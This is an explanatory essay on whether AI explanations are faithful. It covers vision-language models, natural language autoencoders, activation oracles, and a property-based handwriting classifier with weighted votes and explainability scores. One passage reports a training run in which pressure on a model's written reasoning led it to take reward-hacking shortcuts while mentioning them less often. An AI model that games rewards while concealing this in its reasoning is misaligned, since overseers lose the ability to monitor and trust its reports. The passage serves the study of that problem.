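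A vision-language model may also describe visual details that it hardly used. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) altered images and prompts separately to compare their influence on the answers. It concluded that models often rely on correlations in the wording and format of the question rather than on specific visual features. A formatting tag that introduces an answer could be enough to trigger one. Large proprietary models were highly susceptible to bias in the question when the visual evidence was too weak to confirm an answer. A four whose upper strokes almost touch is this kind of evidence. The tests used general visual and mathematical questions, so the effect may differ in size for digits or birds.

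Researchers can ask a model to state a rule and check whether it follows that rule, instead of planting a cue. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) reports that humans follow the rules they give for their own judgments, but vision-language models don't.

Training can also make stated reasons less faithful. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed an existing small run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking (earning rewards through unintended shortcuts) became 61% less frequent, while signs of such shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning,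 mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. A company that trained its classifier to give reasons customers find acceptable would apply similar pressure.

A self-explanation easily passes three of the tests, because a capable model will supply a visible property, its value and a comparison with nine when asked. This makes a false reason hard to spot, since its wording doesn't show whether it also passes the test of faithfulness.

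### Translating internal activity into text

If a model's own account can leave things out, researchers can try to read its internal numbers instead. These numbers, called activations, are the values that one layer passes to the next. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has a method for turning them into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

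1. Record the activation h at one layer of the target model while it processes a text.
2. Insert h into a copy of the model in place of a word. This copy, the verbaliser, writes a short description z.
3. Give z to a shortened copy, the reconstructor, which has to produce an activation ĥ as close to h as possible.
4. Reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjust the reconstructor to make the match closer.

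The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many examples. Always guessing h̄ gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. For three Claude models, the method reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This measure doesn't require z to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and by penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. Either change lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the usable information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

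The descriptions still contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check them against the texts the target had processed, and found a substantial error rate that stayed roughly flat throughout training. Broad themes were right more often than details. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding by another method.

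Used in this way, the descriptions have helped researchers find real faults, as explanations did in the example of the wolves in the snow. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language.

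Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to measuring success by reconstruction. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. A library's shelf mark, for example, identifies exactly one book but reveals little about its plot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence for this from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers applied directly to the activations were better than the descriptions for sorting activations into categories.

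The best reply to this objection comes from experiments that edit the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, the system prompt indicated a reward for even numbers, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

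Šekrst and Geld accept that such results connect the internal state to the output, but they argue that the state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or merely a tendency towards one answer. This distinction matters less for a classifier, because a clerk needs to know that the open top determined the answer, not whether the network believed anything about it. The success rate matters more to her, since an edit that works half the time is weak support for any single explanation.

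A related tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). A clerk's engineer could in principle ask it whether the network had registered a closed loop. But the question itself suggests an answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their oracles confidently made things up and that rewording a question could shift scores by 10% in either direction. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues also report invented and vague answers in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), and their improved training made the oracles only marginally more capable. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle's stated confidence is almost unrelated to whether it is correct. Fine-tuned oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts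 (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026), so a "no" may only mean that the oracle cannot report the property.

As plain reasons, translated activations are weakest where a clerk most needs them. She can check what they state about the input, but not what they state about the network's internal processing. Their most common errors are in details, such as a property's value. They also describe one activation at one layer, which doesn't explain why four scored higher than nine. They have some causal support, so they are closer to faithful than a story written from the scores, but a person would have to confirm each claim separately. The method also requires a model that can write, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes. This rules out a network that only outputs ten digit scores.

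### What a faithful written reason would require

Šekrst and Geld recommend testing an explanation separately from the explanation itself, a standard they take from earlier research on the inside of neural networks. In that research, a Claude model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers' analysis suggested that the model first represented "Texas" and then produced "Austin". To test this, they suppressed the Texas feature and put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the analysis had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed this way. Natural language autoencoders have no separate test built in, because the reconstructor used to judge a description was trained together with the verbaliser that wrote it.

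The same standard applies to a sentence about a handwritten digit, whether a person or a language model wrote it. "This is a four and not a nine because the strokes at the top do not meet" implies that closing the gap should sharply reduce m, the classifier's score for four minus its score for nine. If m falls from 3.0 to −0.5 when an engineer closes the gap, but only to 2.8 when she adds the same amount of ink elsewhere, the gap mattered to the classifier. If m falls only to 2.9 in both cases, the sentence is wrong about why the classifier chose four, even if it describes the digit accurately.

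One edit can't separate the effects of properties that change together. Closing the gap also creates a loop and removes the ends of two strokes, and the classifier may respond to any of these changes. The engineer would need further edits to find out which ones matter.

Edits of this kind show whether a reason includes a property that didn't affect the answer. To find a decisive property that the reason leaves out, the engineer has to plant a cue. The engineer could add the scanner's grey edge to a set of nines and see whether some of the answers change to "four". If some do, and the reasons given for them still mention only loops and gaps, those reasons are unfaithful.

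No one can run these tests on every decision of a busy system, and Šekrst and Geld consider cost the main weakness of the standard. A developer could instead test a sample and publish the share of reasons that pass, just as the Case Western system reports how many of its "four" verdicts are wrong. The clerk would know how far to trust a typical reason, but not whether the one in front of her is an exception. The figure would also apply only to the model version tested. Google's training run more than tripled the share of unmentioned shortcuts, so the developer would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

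## How does a property-based system decide and explain?

Testing written reasons takes a lot of work because one process makes the decision and another writes the reason. A property-based system builds its reason from the steps of the decision itself. One example is the Case Western system, which gave strokes, endpoints, the convex hull and corners as its reasons for reading a digit as a four. Its designers published early versions in 2021 and 2023. *An AI Architecture with the Capability to Explain Recognition Results* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2024) describes a more accurate version and gives one example in enough detail for a reader to redo the arithmetic.

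### Ten flows and a vote

The system classifies handwritten digits and letters using ten properties that its designers chose by hand. *Explainable AI Architectures* defines a suitable property as one that may tell classes apart and can justify a decision to a user. Each property has a transform, an image-processing step that changes the picture to make the property stand out.

| Property | Transform | What the transform brings out |
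|---|---|---|
| Stroke | Skeleton | The character, thinned to fine lines |
| Circle | Hough circle | Circles that fit the ink |
| Ellipse | Hough ellipse | Ellipses that fit the ink |
| Ellipse-circle | Several circles and ellipses | Both kinds of shape together |
| Crossing | Intersection | Points where strokes meet or cross |
| Endpoint | Endpoints | Points where a stroke stops |
| Enclosed region | Flood fill | Areas completely surrounded by ink |
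| Convex hull | Convex hull | The rubber-band outline |
| Line | Hough line | Straight lines |
| Corner | Harris corner | Sharp turns |

The Hough transforms treat each ink pixel as evidence for every line, circle or ellipse that could pass through it, and keep the shapes with the most evidence. The Harris method finds points where the brightness changes sharply in more than one direction.

A flow is a transform paired with its own small classifier. Whitten and his colleagues used either neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units or support vector machines (SVMs), an older kind of classifier that fits boundaries between classes. They trained each classifier only on pictures its transform produced. The convex-hull classifier, for example, receives only outlines, so nothing inside the outline can affect its answer.

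When a new character arrives, the system goes through five steps:

1. Apply the ten transforms to the image.
2. Run each flow's classifier on its transformed image. Each flow votes for one class.
3. Look up the weight of each vote. This is the flow's effectiveness, E(j, c), a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well flow j recognised class c in training.
4. Add up the weights for each class and choose the class with the largest total.
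5. Write a sentence for every class that received a vote.

In symbols, the total weight for class c is

W(c) = Σⱼ E(j, c), over the flows j that voted for c

and the system's confidence in c is that class's share of all the weight:

confidence(c) = W(c) / Σₖ W(k), over the classes k that received votes

Effectiveness varies by class because a property can be useful for one character and useless for another. For example, a well-formed 1 contains no ellipse. The system takes the weights from its knowledge base, which stores the training data and each flow's training results. A flow that has partly memorised its training examples will therefore seem more effective than it is. In the slides' example of a 4, the stroke flow has an effectiveness of 1.0 for that digit, which it would be unlikely to match on new handwriting.

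The sentence comes from a template. Confidence is "low" below 25%, "high" above 75% and "medium" in between. For a letter S, the template might produce "Confidence is high for interpreting this character as an S", followed by "due to" and the names of the properties whose flows voted for S. No language model writes the sentence, so the list of properties always matches the votes.

Researchers had combined classifiers long before they used the combination to explain a decision. Xu, Krzyzak and Suen (1992), in *Methods of combining multiple classifiers and their applications to handwriting recognition*, took up the idea for handwriting, and other work in the 1990s treated several trained networks as a committee. A closer relative is the explainable neural network that Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, developed at the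 bank Wells Fargo. Its output is a weighted sum of the outputs of K small networks:

f(x) = μ + γ₁h₁(β₁ · x) + γ₂h₂(β₂ · x) + … + γ_K h_K(β_K · x)

Each small network h receives one number, a weighted sum β · x of the inputs, and returns another, so a reader can plot it as a curve. Vaughan and his colleagues tested the design on simulated data in which three of five inputs affected the output, one linearly, one quadratically and one cubically. The network recovered the three curves and left the other two inputs unused. Joint effects are harder to read because the reader has to combine curves. If the output depends on the product of two inputs, the network needs two curves, each applied to a weighted sum of both inputs.

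In the handwriting system, people choose the transforms, so every flow has a name from the start. But nobody can draw what a flow does, because one of its small neural networks has about 118,000 weights for a 784-pixel digit image.

### The letter S

The worked example comes from *EMNIST* (2017), a collection of handwritten digits and letters. Its balanced version has 47 classes with the same number of examples in each. It merges some capital letters with their lower-case forms so that a classifier isn't marked wrong for confusing the two. *Intelligent Character Recognition of Handwritten Forms with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists lower-case s in the same class as capital S.

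The flows use SVMs to read a handwritten S. The published calculation also includes an eleventh flow with no property, so the confidence figures below are recalculated for the ten property flows alone. The third column gives the share of all training characters for which the flow gives the same answer, right or wrong.

| Flow | Vote | How often it gives this answer | Recall | Precision | Product of four measures |
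|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | S | 2.2% | 92.3% | 91% | 0.834 |
| Corner | S | 2.1% | 50.9% | 51% | 0.251 |
| Line | S | 2.1% | 49.5% | 50% | 0.240 |
| Endpoint | S | 2.2% | 49.6% | 47% | 0.227 |
| Ellipse-circle | 1 | 17.6% | 99.5% | 12% | 0.085 |
| Circle | 1 | 17.9% | 99.5% | 12% | 0.083 |
| Crossing | 1 | 28.4% | 98.5% | 7% | 0.039 |
| Enclosed region | 1 | 65.9% | 100.0% | 3% | 0.004 |
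| Convex hull | E | 1.3% | 26.0% | 42% | 0.107 |
| Ellipse | n | 0.6% | 10.8% | 39% | 0.041 |

(The published number of false positives for the endpoint flow looks like a misprint, so its row uses the true negatives instead.)

S and 1 have four votes each, so the weights decide the result. The designers had originally used recall as the measure of effectiveness. With recall, the totals are

W(1) = 0.995 + 0.995 + 0.985 + 1.000 = 3.975

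W(S) = 0.923 + 0.509 + 0.495 + 0.496 = 2.423

E adds 0.260 and n adds 0.108. The system therefore classifies the letter as a 1, with 58.7% confidence, compared with 35.8% for S.

In the 2024 version, effectiveness is the product of precision, accuracy, recall and specificity, called E_PARS. The votes are the same as before, but the totals are now 1.552 for S and 0.211 for 1. With E and n included, S wins with 81.3% confidence, against 11.0% for 1.

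The enclosed-region flow accounts for much of the difference between the two weights. It answers "1" for about two thirds of all characters. It can hardly miss a real 1 that way, so its recall is almost perfect, and with recall as the weight its vote counts for more than any other. But only 2.1% of the characters are 1s. When the flow answers "1", the chance that the character really is a 1 rises only to 3.2%. The product takes this into account because precision and specificity fall with every false alarm:

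enclosed region, "1": 0.032 × 0.36 × 1.00 × 0.35 ≈ 0.004

stroke, "S": 0.91 × 0.996 × 0.92 × 0.998 ≈ 0.83

Under recall, the enclosed-region vote was slightly heavier than the stroke vote. Under the product, it is about 200 times lighter.

Whitten and his colleagues don't explain why this flow outputs "1" so often, but the reason may be that many characters have no closed loop. By a rough count, 29 of the 47 characters (62%) have none when neatly written, which is close to the 66% of inputs for which the flow outputs "1". The transform has nothing to bring out in these characters, so they may all look much the same to the classifier, which still has to vote for one of the 47 classes. If this explanation is right, the flow correctly detected that the S has no loop, but the voting system could record this only as a vote for a particular character.

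An even more extreme flow, on the MNIST digits, used a transform called skeleton fill and labelled every digit in the training data "1". Its recall for "1" was perfect, and its accuracy for each of the other nine digits was about 90%, although it never recognised any of them. The designers left it out of the system.

### How much the choice of weight matters

Some weighting is necessary. In the slides' example of a 4, five of the ten property flows voted for 0, four for 4 and one for 9, so a simple count would have misclassified the digit as a 0. The five votes for 0 had a combined weight of 0.151, while the four votes for 4 had 3.338.

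Whitten and colleagues compared fourteen measures of effectiveness. For six of them, the table shows the percentage of characters that the ten property flows together classified correctly.

| Weight | MNIST, neural networks | MNIST, SVMs | EMNIST, neural networks | EMNIST, SVMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 52.4 | 85.1 | 2.5 | 50.5 |
| Accuracy | 85.6 | 92.0 | 47.7 | 68.0 |
| F1 | 91.9 | 93.5 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
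| Precision | 94.4 | 94.2 | 70.4 | 74.7 |
| Precision × recall | 94.3 | 94.8 | 71.1 | 75.9 |
| Product of all four | 95.5 | 95.4 | 71.7 | 75.9 |

With small neural networks on MNIST, changing only the weight, from recall to the product, raised accuracy from 52.4% to 95.5%. On EMNIST, the same networks weighted by recall did barely better than random guessing, which would be right 2.1% of the time.

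Most of this gain comes from precision. Precision alone reaches 94.4% on MNIST with neural networks, and the other three factors add only 1.1 points. With SVMs on EMNIST, precision times recall does exactly as well as the full product. The new measure is therefore a modest refinement of the simple idea of trusting a vote according to how often that vote has been right.

The rise from 52.4% also overstates the improvement over the earlier system. That system used recall too, but its classifiers output a probability for each class instead of an all-or-nothing vote, and it reached about 92% on MNIST. When a flow is uncertain, probabilities do less damage than a full vote for one class. Combining probabilities with the new weight gave 96.1% accuracy, about 4 points higher than the earlier system.

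There is also a theory of how to weigh votes. Kuncheva and Rodríguez (2012), in *A weighted voting framework for classifiers ensembles*, derived the best rule for classifiers that vote independently once the true class is fixed:

log P(c | votes) = constant + log P(c) + Σⱼ log P(vote of flow j | c)

This rule requires knowing how often each flow gives each answer for each true class. The flow's recalls are enough only if its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other classes. The enclosed-region flow's wrong answers are very uneven, since it answers "1" for 65% of the characters that are not 1s. Even when wrong answers are spread evenly, the best rule adds up log(recall / (1 − recall)) for the votes rather than the recalls themselves. It also lowers a class's score when a flow that usually recognises that class votes for something else. The handwriting system ignores such missing votes.

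The published counts allow a rough version of this calculation for the letter S. The enclosed-region flow answers "1" for nearly all real 1s and for 65% of other characters, so its vote multiplies the odds of a 1 by 1.00/0.65, or about 1.5. The stroke flow answers "S" for 92% of real Ss and for only 0.2% of other characters, so its vote multiplies the odds of an S by about 450. If the four flows that voted for 1 were independent, they would together multiply the odds of a 1 by about 220, less than half the stroke flow's factor. Even 220 is probably too high, because the circle and ellipse-circle flows have almost identical records and may be counting the same evidence twice.

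Whitten and his colleagues did not include the full rule among the fourteen weights they compared. With ten flows and 47 classes, the full rule requires a table of 22,090 numbers, while recall requires 470. In simulations by Kuncheva and Rodríguez, the full rule was best when the numbers were exact but could become the worst when they were noisy. Across 73 real data sets, they found no clear winner, though the full rule did better on problems with many classes of fairly equal size. EMNIST is such a problem, so the rule would be worth trying there.

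The product is not the best weight for every problem. Its designers, Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, returned to hardware trojans in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026). They used five measurements of each logic gate in a circuit and trained a separate classifier on each of the 31 possible combinations. The test data contained 72 trojan gates among 11,392. With the product as the weight, the vote found 88.9% of the trojan gates, but its precision was 1.7%, or nearly 60 false alarms for every trojan gate it found. The researchers then weighted the same classifiers by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which suits classes of very different sizes, and required a larger share of the vote before flagging a gate. Precision rose to 78.1%, but recall fell to 34.7%. They changed the weight and the threshold together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.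 On MNIST, with neural networks, the Matthews coefficient had scored 92.6%, against 95.5% for the product.

### What the sentence leaves out

For the letter S, the 2024 system reports high confidence "due to the stroke, corner, endpoint, and line properties". This accurately describes the vote, because those four flows did vote for S. The lightest of their votes, endpoint at 0.227, outweighs the four votes for 1 combined, at 0.211, so the system would still have chosen S if any three of the four flows had abstained. Anyone with the table of weights can work this out by addition, whereas learning the same thing about an ordinary neural network requires an experiment.

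However, the sentence doesn't show that the stroke flow supplied 54% of the weight for S, or that no single flow was necessary. With recall as the weight, the system rated 1 as more likely than S, but its sentence for S listed the same four properties in the same order and changed only the word for the level of confidence.

A larger problem is that the explanation names properties without giving their values, as in the sentence for the four. An S and a plain 1 both have two endpoints, so "endpoint" doesn't show a reader why the letter is an S and not a 1.

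The sentence for the runner-up is worse. It attributes the possibility of a 1 to "the enclosed region, circle, ellipse-circle, and crossing properties". A reader will take this to mean that the character contains an enclosed region and a circle, but neither an S nor a 1 has these. If the enclosed-region flow votes for 1 when it finds no loop, the reader will conclude the opposite of what the flow detected.

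Even if the template included what each transform found, it would not explain the votes, because each flow contains an opaque classifier. The endpoint classifier is trained on images with the endpoints emphasized, and it can learn any pattern in them that helps it choose the right class, such as the number of endpoints, their height on the page or their distance from the margin. If a scanner's grey edge survived the line transform as a long vertical line, the line flow could learn to rely on it, and the template's sentence would attribute the vote to "the line property".

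A property's name is more informative when its transform removes more of the image. A convex hull keeps only the outline, so a vote from that flow must be based on the outline. A skeleton removes little more than the thickness of the ink, leaving almost the whole shape of the letter. The stroke flow's effectiveness for S is 0.834, while a classifier trained on the untouched images scores 0.839. A reader given the explanation "due to the stroke property" therefore learns little more than that the letter is shaped like an S, and this property has the most influence on the decision.

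The sentence therefore correctly identifies which flows voted, but not necessarily what determined their votes. Without values, it also gives a layperson no claim to check.

Whitten and colleagues justify their system mainly by arguing that the alternatives, highlighted regions and analyses of a network's weights, don't explain a decision in plain terms. They say they aren't trying to compete with the most accurate recognition methods. Their system gives the user a ranked list of possible answers, each with a confidence and a list of properties, whereas an ordinary classifier gives one label. It also restricts what each part of the decision can depend on, which no heat map does. An engineer who edits a character can watch the votes change one by one. If she closes the gap at the top of a four, the enclosed-region flow detects the new loop and the endpoint flow detects fewer endpoints.

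In their first attempt at hardware trojans, *An AI Architecture with the Capability to Classify and Explain Hardware Trojans* (2024), Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou had to leave out votes with a weight below 0.05, because otherwise every explanation listed all 31 combinations of measurements. The explanation for one correctly identified trojan still listed fifteen combinations, fourteen of which combined three or more measurements. They judged such reasons to have "only marginal utility" and found it more helpful to show engineers the most similar gates from the training data, with references to the circuits they came from.

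*Explainable AI Architectures* rates the properties as a good way to explain handwritten digits, but concludes that showing similar past cases gave better accuracy and better explanations across the project as a whole. But the slides also note that past cases show what the training data contained, not how the model reached its decision.

### What a fuller sentence would need

For the letter S, the system might explain, "This is an S and not a 1 because the stroke curves one way and then the other, whereas the stroke of a 1 runs straight." To write this, the system would have to keep the values its transforms already produce, such as the number of enclosed regions and the positions of the endpoints and corners. At present, the classifier takes these values and outputs only a vote. The system would also need to know which values are typical of the runner-up, in this case the 1. Developers could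 run the transforms on all the 1s in the knowledge base, which holds the training images, and record, for example, how many have a sharp turn near the middle.

The 2026 work on trojans partly does this. One of its explanations reads "High LGFi = 12 at 2 levels upstream combined with low FFo = 1", followed by the interpretation that this matches the pattern of a rare-event trigger. LGFi is the number of inputs to the logic gates two levels before the suspect gate, and FFo is the number of levels from the gate to the next flip-flop, a component that stores one bit. An engineer can look up both values in the circuit design. The interpretation also makes sense, because attackers want a trojan to stay hidden during testing, and a trigger that requires one particular combination of 12 inputs responds to only one of the 4,096 possible combinations.

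This explanation is specific and can be checked, but the values were easier to include because the measurements were already numbers. Each of the 31 classifiers is a collection of 100 decision trees, so it is uncertain whether the classifier flagged the gate because those values were high and low. Whitten and colleagues also did not test the explanations on practising engineers.

A user also needs the error rate, which the 2025 version of the handwriting system reports with each answer and breaks down by type of mistake. For an answer of "four", the error rate is 1.9%, and the digit is really a nine in 0.9% of cases and a seven in 0.3%. For an answer of "nine", the error rate is 2.6%, and the digit is really a four in 1.4% of cases. A clerk can use these figures to see which mistake to look for. They come from a count of past results, so they don't depend on anyone's interpretation of a property.

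These error rates are averages over all fours, however. A clean four and one whose upper strokes almost touch both get 1.9%, although the second is surely more likely to be a nine. An error rate for fours with a similar pattern of votes would be more useful.

The error rate also appears beside a confidence of 87%, and a clerk could easily read the two as conflicting estimates of the same thing. The system's confidence is a share of the weighted vote, not a probability of being right. For the letter S, it rose from 36% to 81% when the designers changed the formula for the weights, though the letter and the votes were the same. The system could convert confidence into a probability by counting how often past answers with a similar confidence were correct.

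Finally, a fuller sentence would have to mention only values that influenced the decision. For the slides' four, the enclosed-region flow voted for zero, with a weight of 0.021, and contributed nothing to the total for four. So even if the digit has an open top, saying that it is not a nine because it has no closed loop would be unfaithful to the decision, unless the developers could show that a flow that voted for four had responded to the missing loop.

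## What does adding an opaque model to a property-based system gain and cost?

Deciding only through named properties makes the handwriting system less accurate. *Explainable AI Architectures* measures the loss on MNIST for four kinds of classifier, testing each kind alone on the raw image, inside each of the ten property flows, and in a hybrid that adds an eleventh, opaque flow. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of digits classified correctly. The last column gives the hybrid's average explainability score, the share of the weighted votes that came from flows with a named property.

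| Classifier | Opaque, alone | Ten property flows | Hybrid | Hybrid's explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 98.3 | 96.2 | 97.9 | 67.2 |
| SVM | 97.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 | 76.8 |
| Convolutional network | 99.4 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 75.5 |
| ResNet-50 (a very deep convolutional network) | 98.9 | 97.6 | 98.8 | 69.9 |

For the convolutional network, the ten property flows are 2.1 points less accurate than the opaque model. Their error rate is 2.7% instead of 0.6%, about four and a half times as high. For the other three kinds of classifier, the property flows make slightly more than twice as many errors as the opaque model.

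### The eleventh flow

The extra flow has no transform, so its classifier trains on the untouched images. The system weights its vote by its effectiveness, as it does for every other flow. Many property flows recognise characters poorly, often because the property doesn't apply to every class, so Whitten and colleagues added this flow.

With convolutional networks, the eleventh flow raises accuracy on MNIST from 97.3% to 98.7%, which halves the errors. On EMNIST, it raises accuracy from 71.7% to 77.4% with small neural networks and from 75.9% to 81.0% with SVMs, removing about a fifth of the errors in each case. The EMNIST comparison covers only the two versions of the voting system, so it doesn't show how far the hybrid falls short of an opaque classifier used alone.

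On MNIST, every hybrid is less accurate than its opaque model alone. The opaque flow has only one of eleven votes, so weaker flows can outvote it. If the convolutional network in the eleventh flow is as accurate as the one tested alone, it is outvoted despite being right on at least 70 of every 10,000 digits.

The handwritten letter S from the 2024 paper shows how this happens. With recall as the weight, the opaque flow correctly voted for S, bringing its total to 3.346. But the four flows that voted for 1 had a combined weight of 3.975, so the system still classified the image as 1. With small neural networks on MNIST and the same poor weights, adding the opaque flow raised accuracy from 52.4% to only 68.0%, although such a network alone classifies about 98% of digits correctly.

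The opaque model is therefore the better choice for anyone who needs only the label. The convolutional hybrid is 0.7 points less accurate, but it gives the user a ranked list of answers with the properties that supported each one. The property flows' votes influence the hybrid's answer. If a developer instead printed those votes next to the opaque network's answer, accuracy would stay at 99.4%, but it would be false to say that the answer was "due to" the votes, because they had no influence on it. For ResNet-50, the hybrid is 0.1 points less accurate, a difference of ten digits in 10,000 that could be chance.

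### The explainability score

Because part of the vote now has no property behind it, Whitten and colleagues report how large the named part is. The explainability score for class c is

Ex(c) = Σⱼ E(j, c) Xⱼ / Σⱼ E(j, c), over the flows j that voted for c

where E(j, c) is the flow's effectiveness and Xⱼ is a value from 0 to 1 that the designer gives to each flow. In the handwriting system, Xⱼ is 1 for all ten property flows and 0 for the opaque flow.

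For the letter S, the four property flows that vote for S have a combined weight of 1.552 with the better weights. The opaque flow also votes for S and adds 0.839, for a total of 2.391. This raises confidence in S from 81.3% to 86.9% and lowers explainability from 100% to 64.9% (1.552/2.391).

The user still sees a sentence attributing the S to "the stroke, corner, endpoint, and line properties", although the heaviest single vote now comes from the opaque flow. Only the score printed beside the sentence indicates that vote. The explanation in the slides' example of a four also leaves out the opaque vote, which has the maximum weight of 1.0 and counts toward the 87% confidence. The example's explainability is 76.9%.

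The score depends on the designer's choice of Xⱼ. The stroke flow gets the full value of 1, although its transform keeps almost all of the letter's shape. A stricter designer who treated it as opaque would give it 0, and the explainability of the S would drop to 30.0%, though the votes and the decision would not change.

A high explainability score also doesn't mean the reason is good. When recall was the weight, the wrong answer, 1, scored 100%, while S scored 72.4%. The reason given for 1 named an enclosed region and a circle, but the letter has neither. The score counts votes from flows with names, regardless of whether the named property is present in the image, whether the sentence gives its value or whether the flow's classifier used it.

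In their first study of hardware trojans, Whitten and colleagues replaced the designer's judgment with a formula. Each "property" there was a combination of m of the five available measurements of a logic gate, and its value was

X = 1 − (m − 1)/4

A single measurement therefore scores 1, a pair 0.75 and all five together 0. The system identified one trojan with 99.6% confidence, but the decision's explainability score was only 41.1% because nearly all the combinations behind it had three or more measurements. A false alarm on a harmless gate scored higher, at 47.2%. The formula gives higher scores to shorter combinations, which are easier to read but not always more informative. An engineer may learn more from "many inputs, close to an output" than from either measurement alone, because a trojan that leaks data needs both a rare trigger and a route out of the chip.

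Language models now have a similar measure. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from concepts and an unexplained remainder. The paper's "concept contribution" measures how much of a prediction comes through the concepts. The model learned some of these concepts in training without labels, so a high contribution doesn't guarantee that the prediction can be explained in words. Developers can also raise any ratio of this kind to 100% by deleting the unexplained part. In the convolutional handwriting system, this would remove the eleventh flow and reduce accuracy by 1.4 points.

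### Did the opaque vote change the answer?

A clerk cannot tell from "explainability 65%" whether the named properties alone would have chosen the same character. For the letter S they would have, because S still beats 1 by 1.552 to 0.211 without the opaque vote. For another character, the named flows might give 2.0 to four and 2.4 to nine, with an opaque vote of 1.0 going to four. Four would then win by 3.0 to 2.4 with an explainability of 67%, slightly higher than that of the S, even though the named properties alone would have chosen nine.

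Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a measure that tells these two cases apart. They study neural networks that predict a class from named properties plus a "sidechannel" of numbers without names. They disable the sidechannel by replacing its values with ones that don't depend on the input, and then count how often the answer stays the same:

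SIS = (inputs with the same answer in both modes) / (all inputs)

SIS stands for sidechannel independence score. For the handwriting system, the equivalent is to leave out the eleventh vote and count again.

We can estimate the result for the convolutional version from the published accuracies, assuming the hybrid uses the same ten property flows as the system without the opaque flow. The two systems can disagree only on digits that at least one of them gets wrong, which is at most 2.7% + 1.3% = 4.0% of digits. They must disagree on at least 1.4%, because their accuracies differ by that much. The equivalent of the SIS is therefore between 96.0% and 98.6%, far above the average explainability of 75.5%. On MNIST, the opaque flow supplies about a quarter of the winning weight but rarely changes the answer.

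However, the whole gain in accuracy comes from those rare cases, because the opaque vote can correct an answer only by changing it. When the hybrid correctly classifies a digit that the ten flows misclassify, the named properties, taken together, favoured a wrong class, and the explanation lists only the properties that agreed with the opaque flow. Such digits are probably the unclear ones, such as a four whose upper strokes almost touch, for which a clerk is most likely to want a reason.

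The same calculation is much less informative on EMNIST. With small neural networks, the opaque vote changes at least 5.7% of the answers, but it could change as many as half.

The system could tell the user when this has happened. No vote can weigh more than 1, so if the leading class is ahead by more than 1 on named votes alone, the opaque flow cannot overturn the result. The S is ahead by 1.34 and the slides' four by 2.84. For such characters, the system could truthfully say that the named properties determined the answer, and for the rest it could warn that they might not have. These messages would not change the labels, so accuracy would stay the same.

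This would bring the system closer to another kind of hybrid, in which each input goes to either an interpretable model or an opaque one. In *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019), transparency is the percentage of inputs that the interpretable model handles. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) uses the same measure to compare such systems at different levels of accuracy. These systems give a complete reason for some answers and none for the rest, whereas the eleventh flow gives a reason for every answer but may leave out the deciding vote.

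Debot and Marra also found that networks trained only for accuracy depend heavily on the sidechannel. This happened even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the named properties were the digits themselves, which fully determine the sum. Debot and Marra then added a penalty for every difference between the answers with and without the sidechannel. In a simple model for photographs of celebrities, the penalty reduced accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%. In the part of the model that judged whether a person looked young, the large weights moved from unnamed numbers to properties such as grey hair.

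For some models, the penalty reduced accuracy much more. Suppose a class requires exactly one of two properties. No weighted sum of the two properties can express this rule, so a model that only adds up weights has to get the missing combination from the sidechannel. On the addition task, models of this kind were either accurate and completely dependent on the sidechannel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. The handwriting vote has a similar limitation because each property flow votes without access to the others' results. Part of the opaque flow's contribution may therefore be combinations of properties that people could name.

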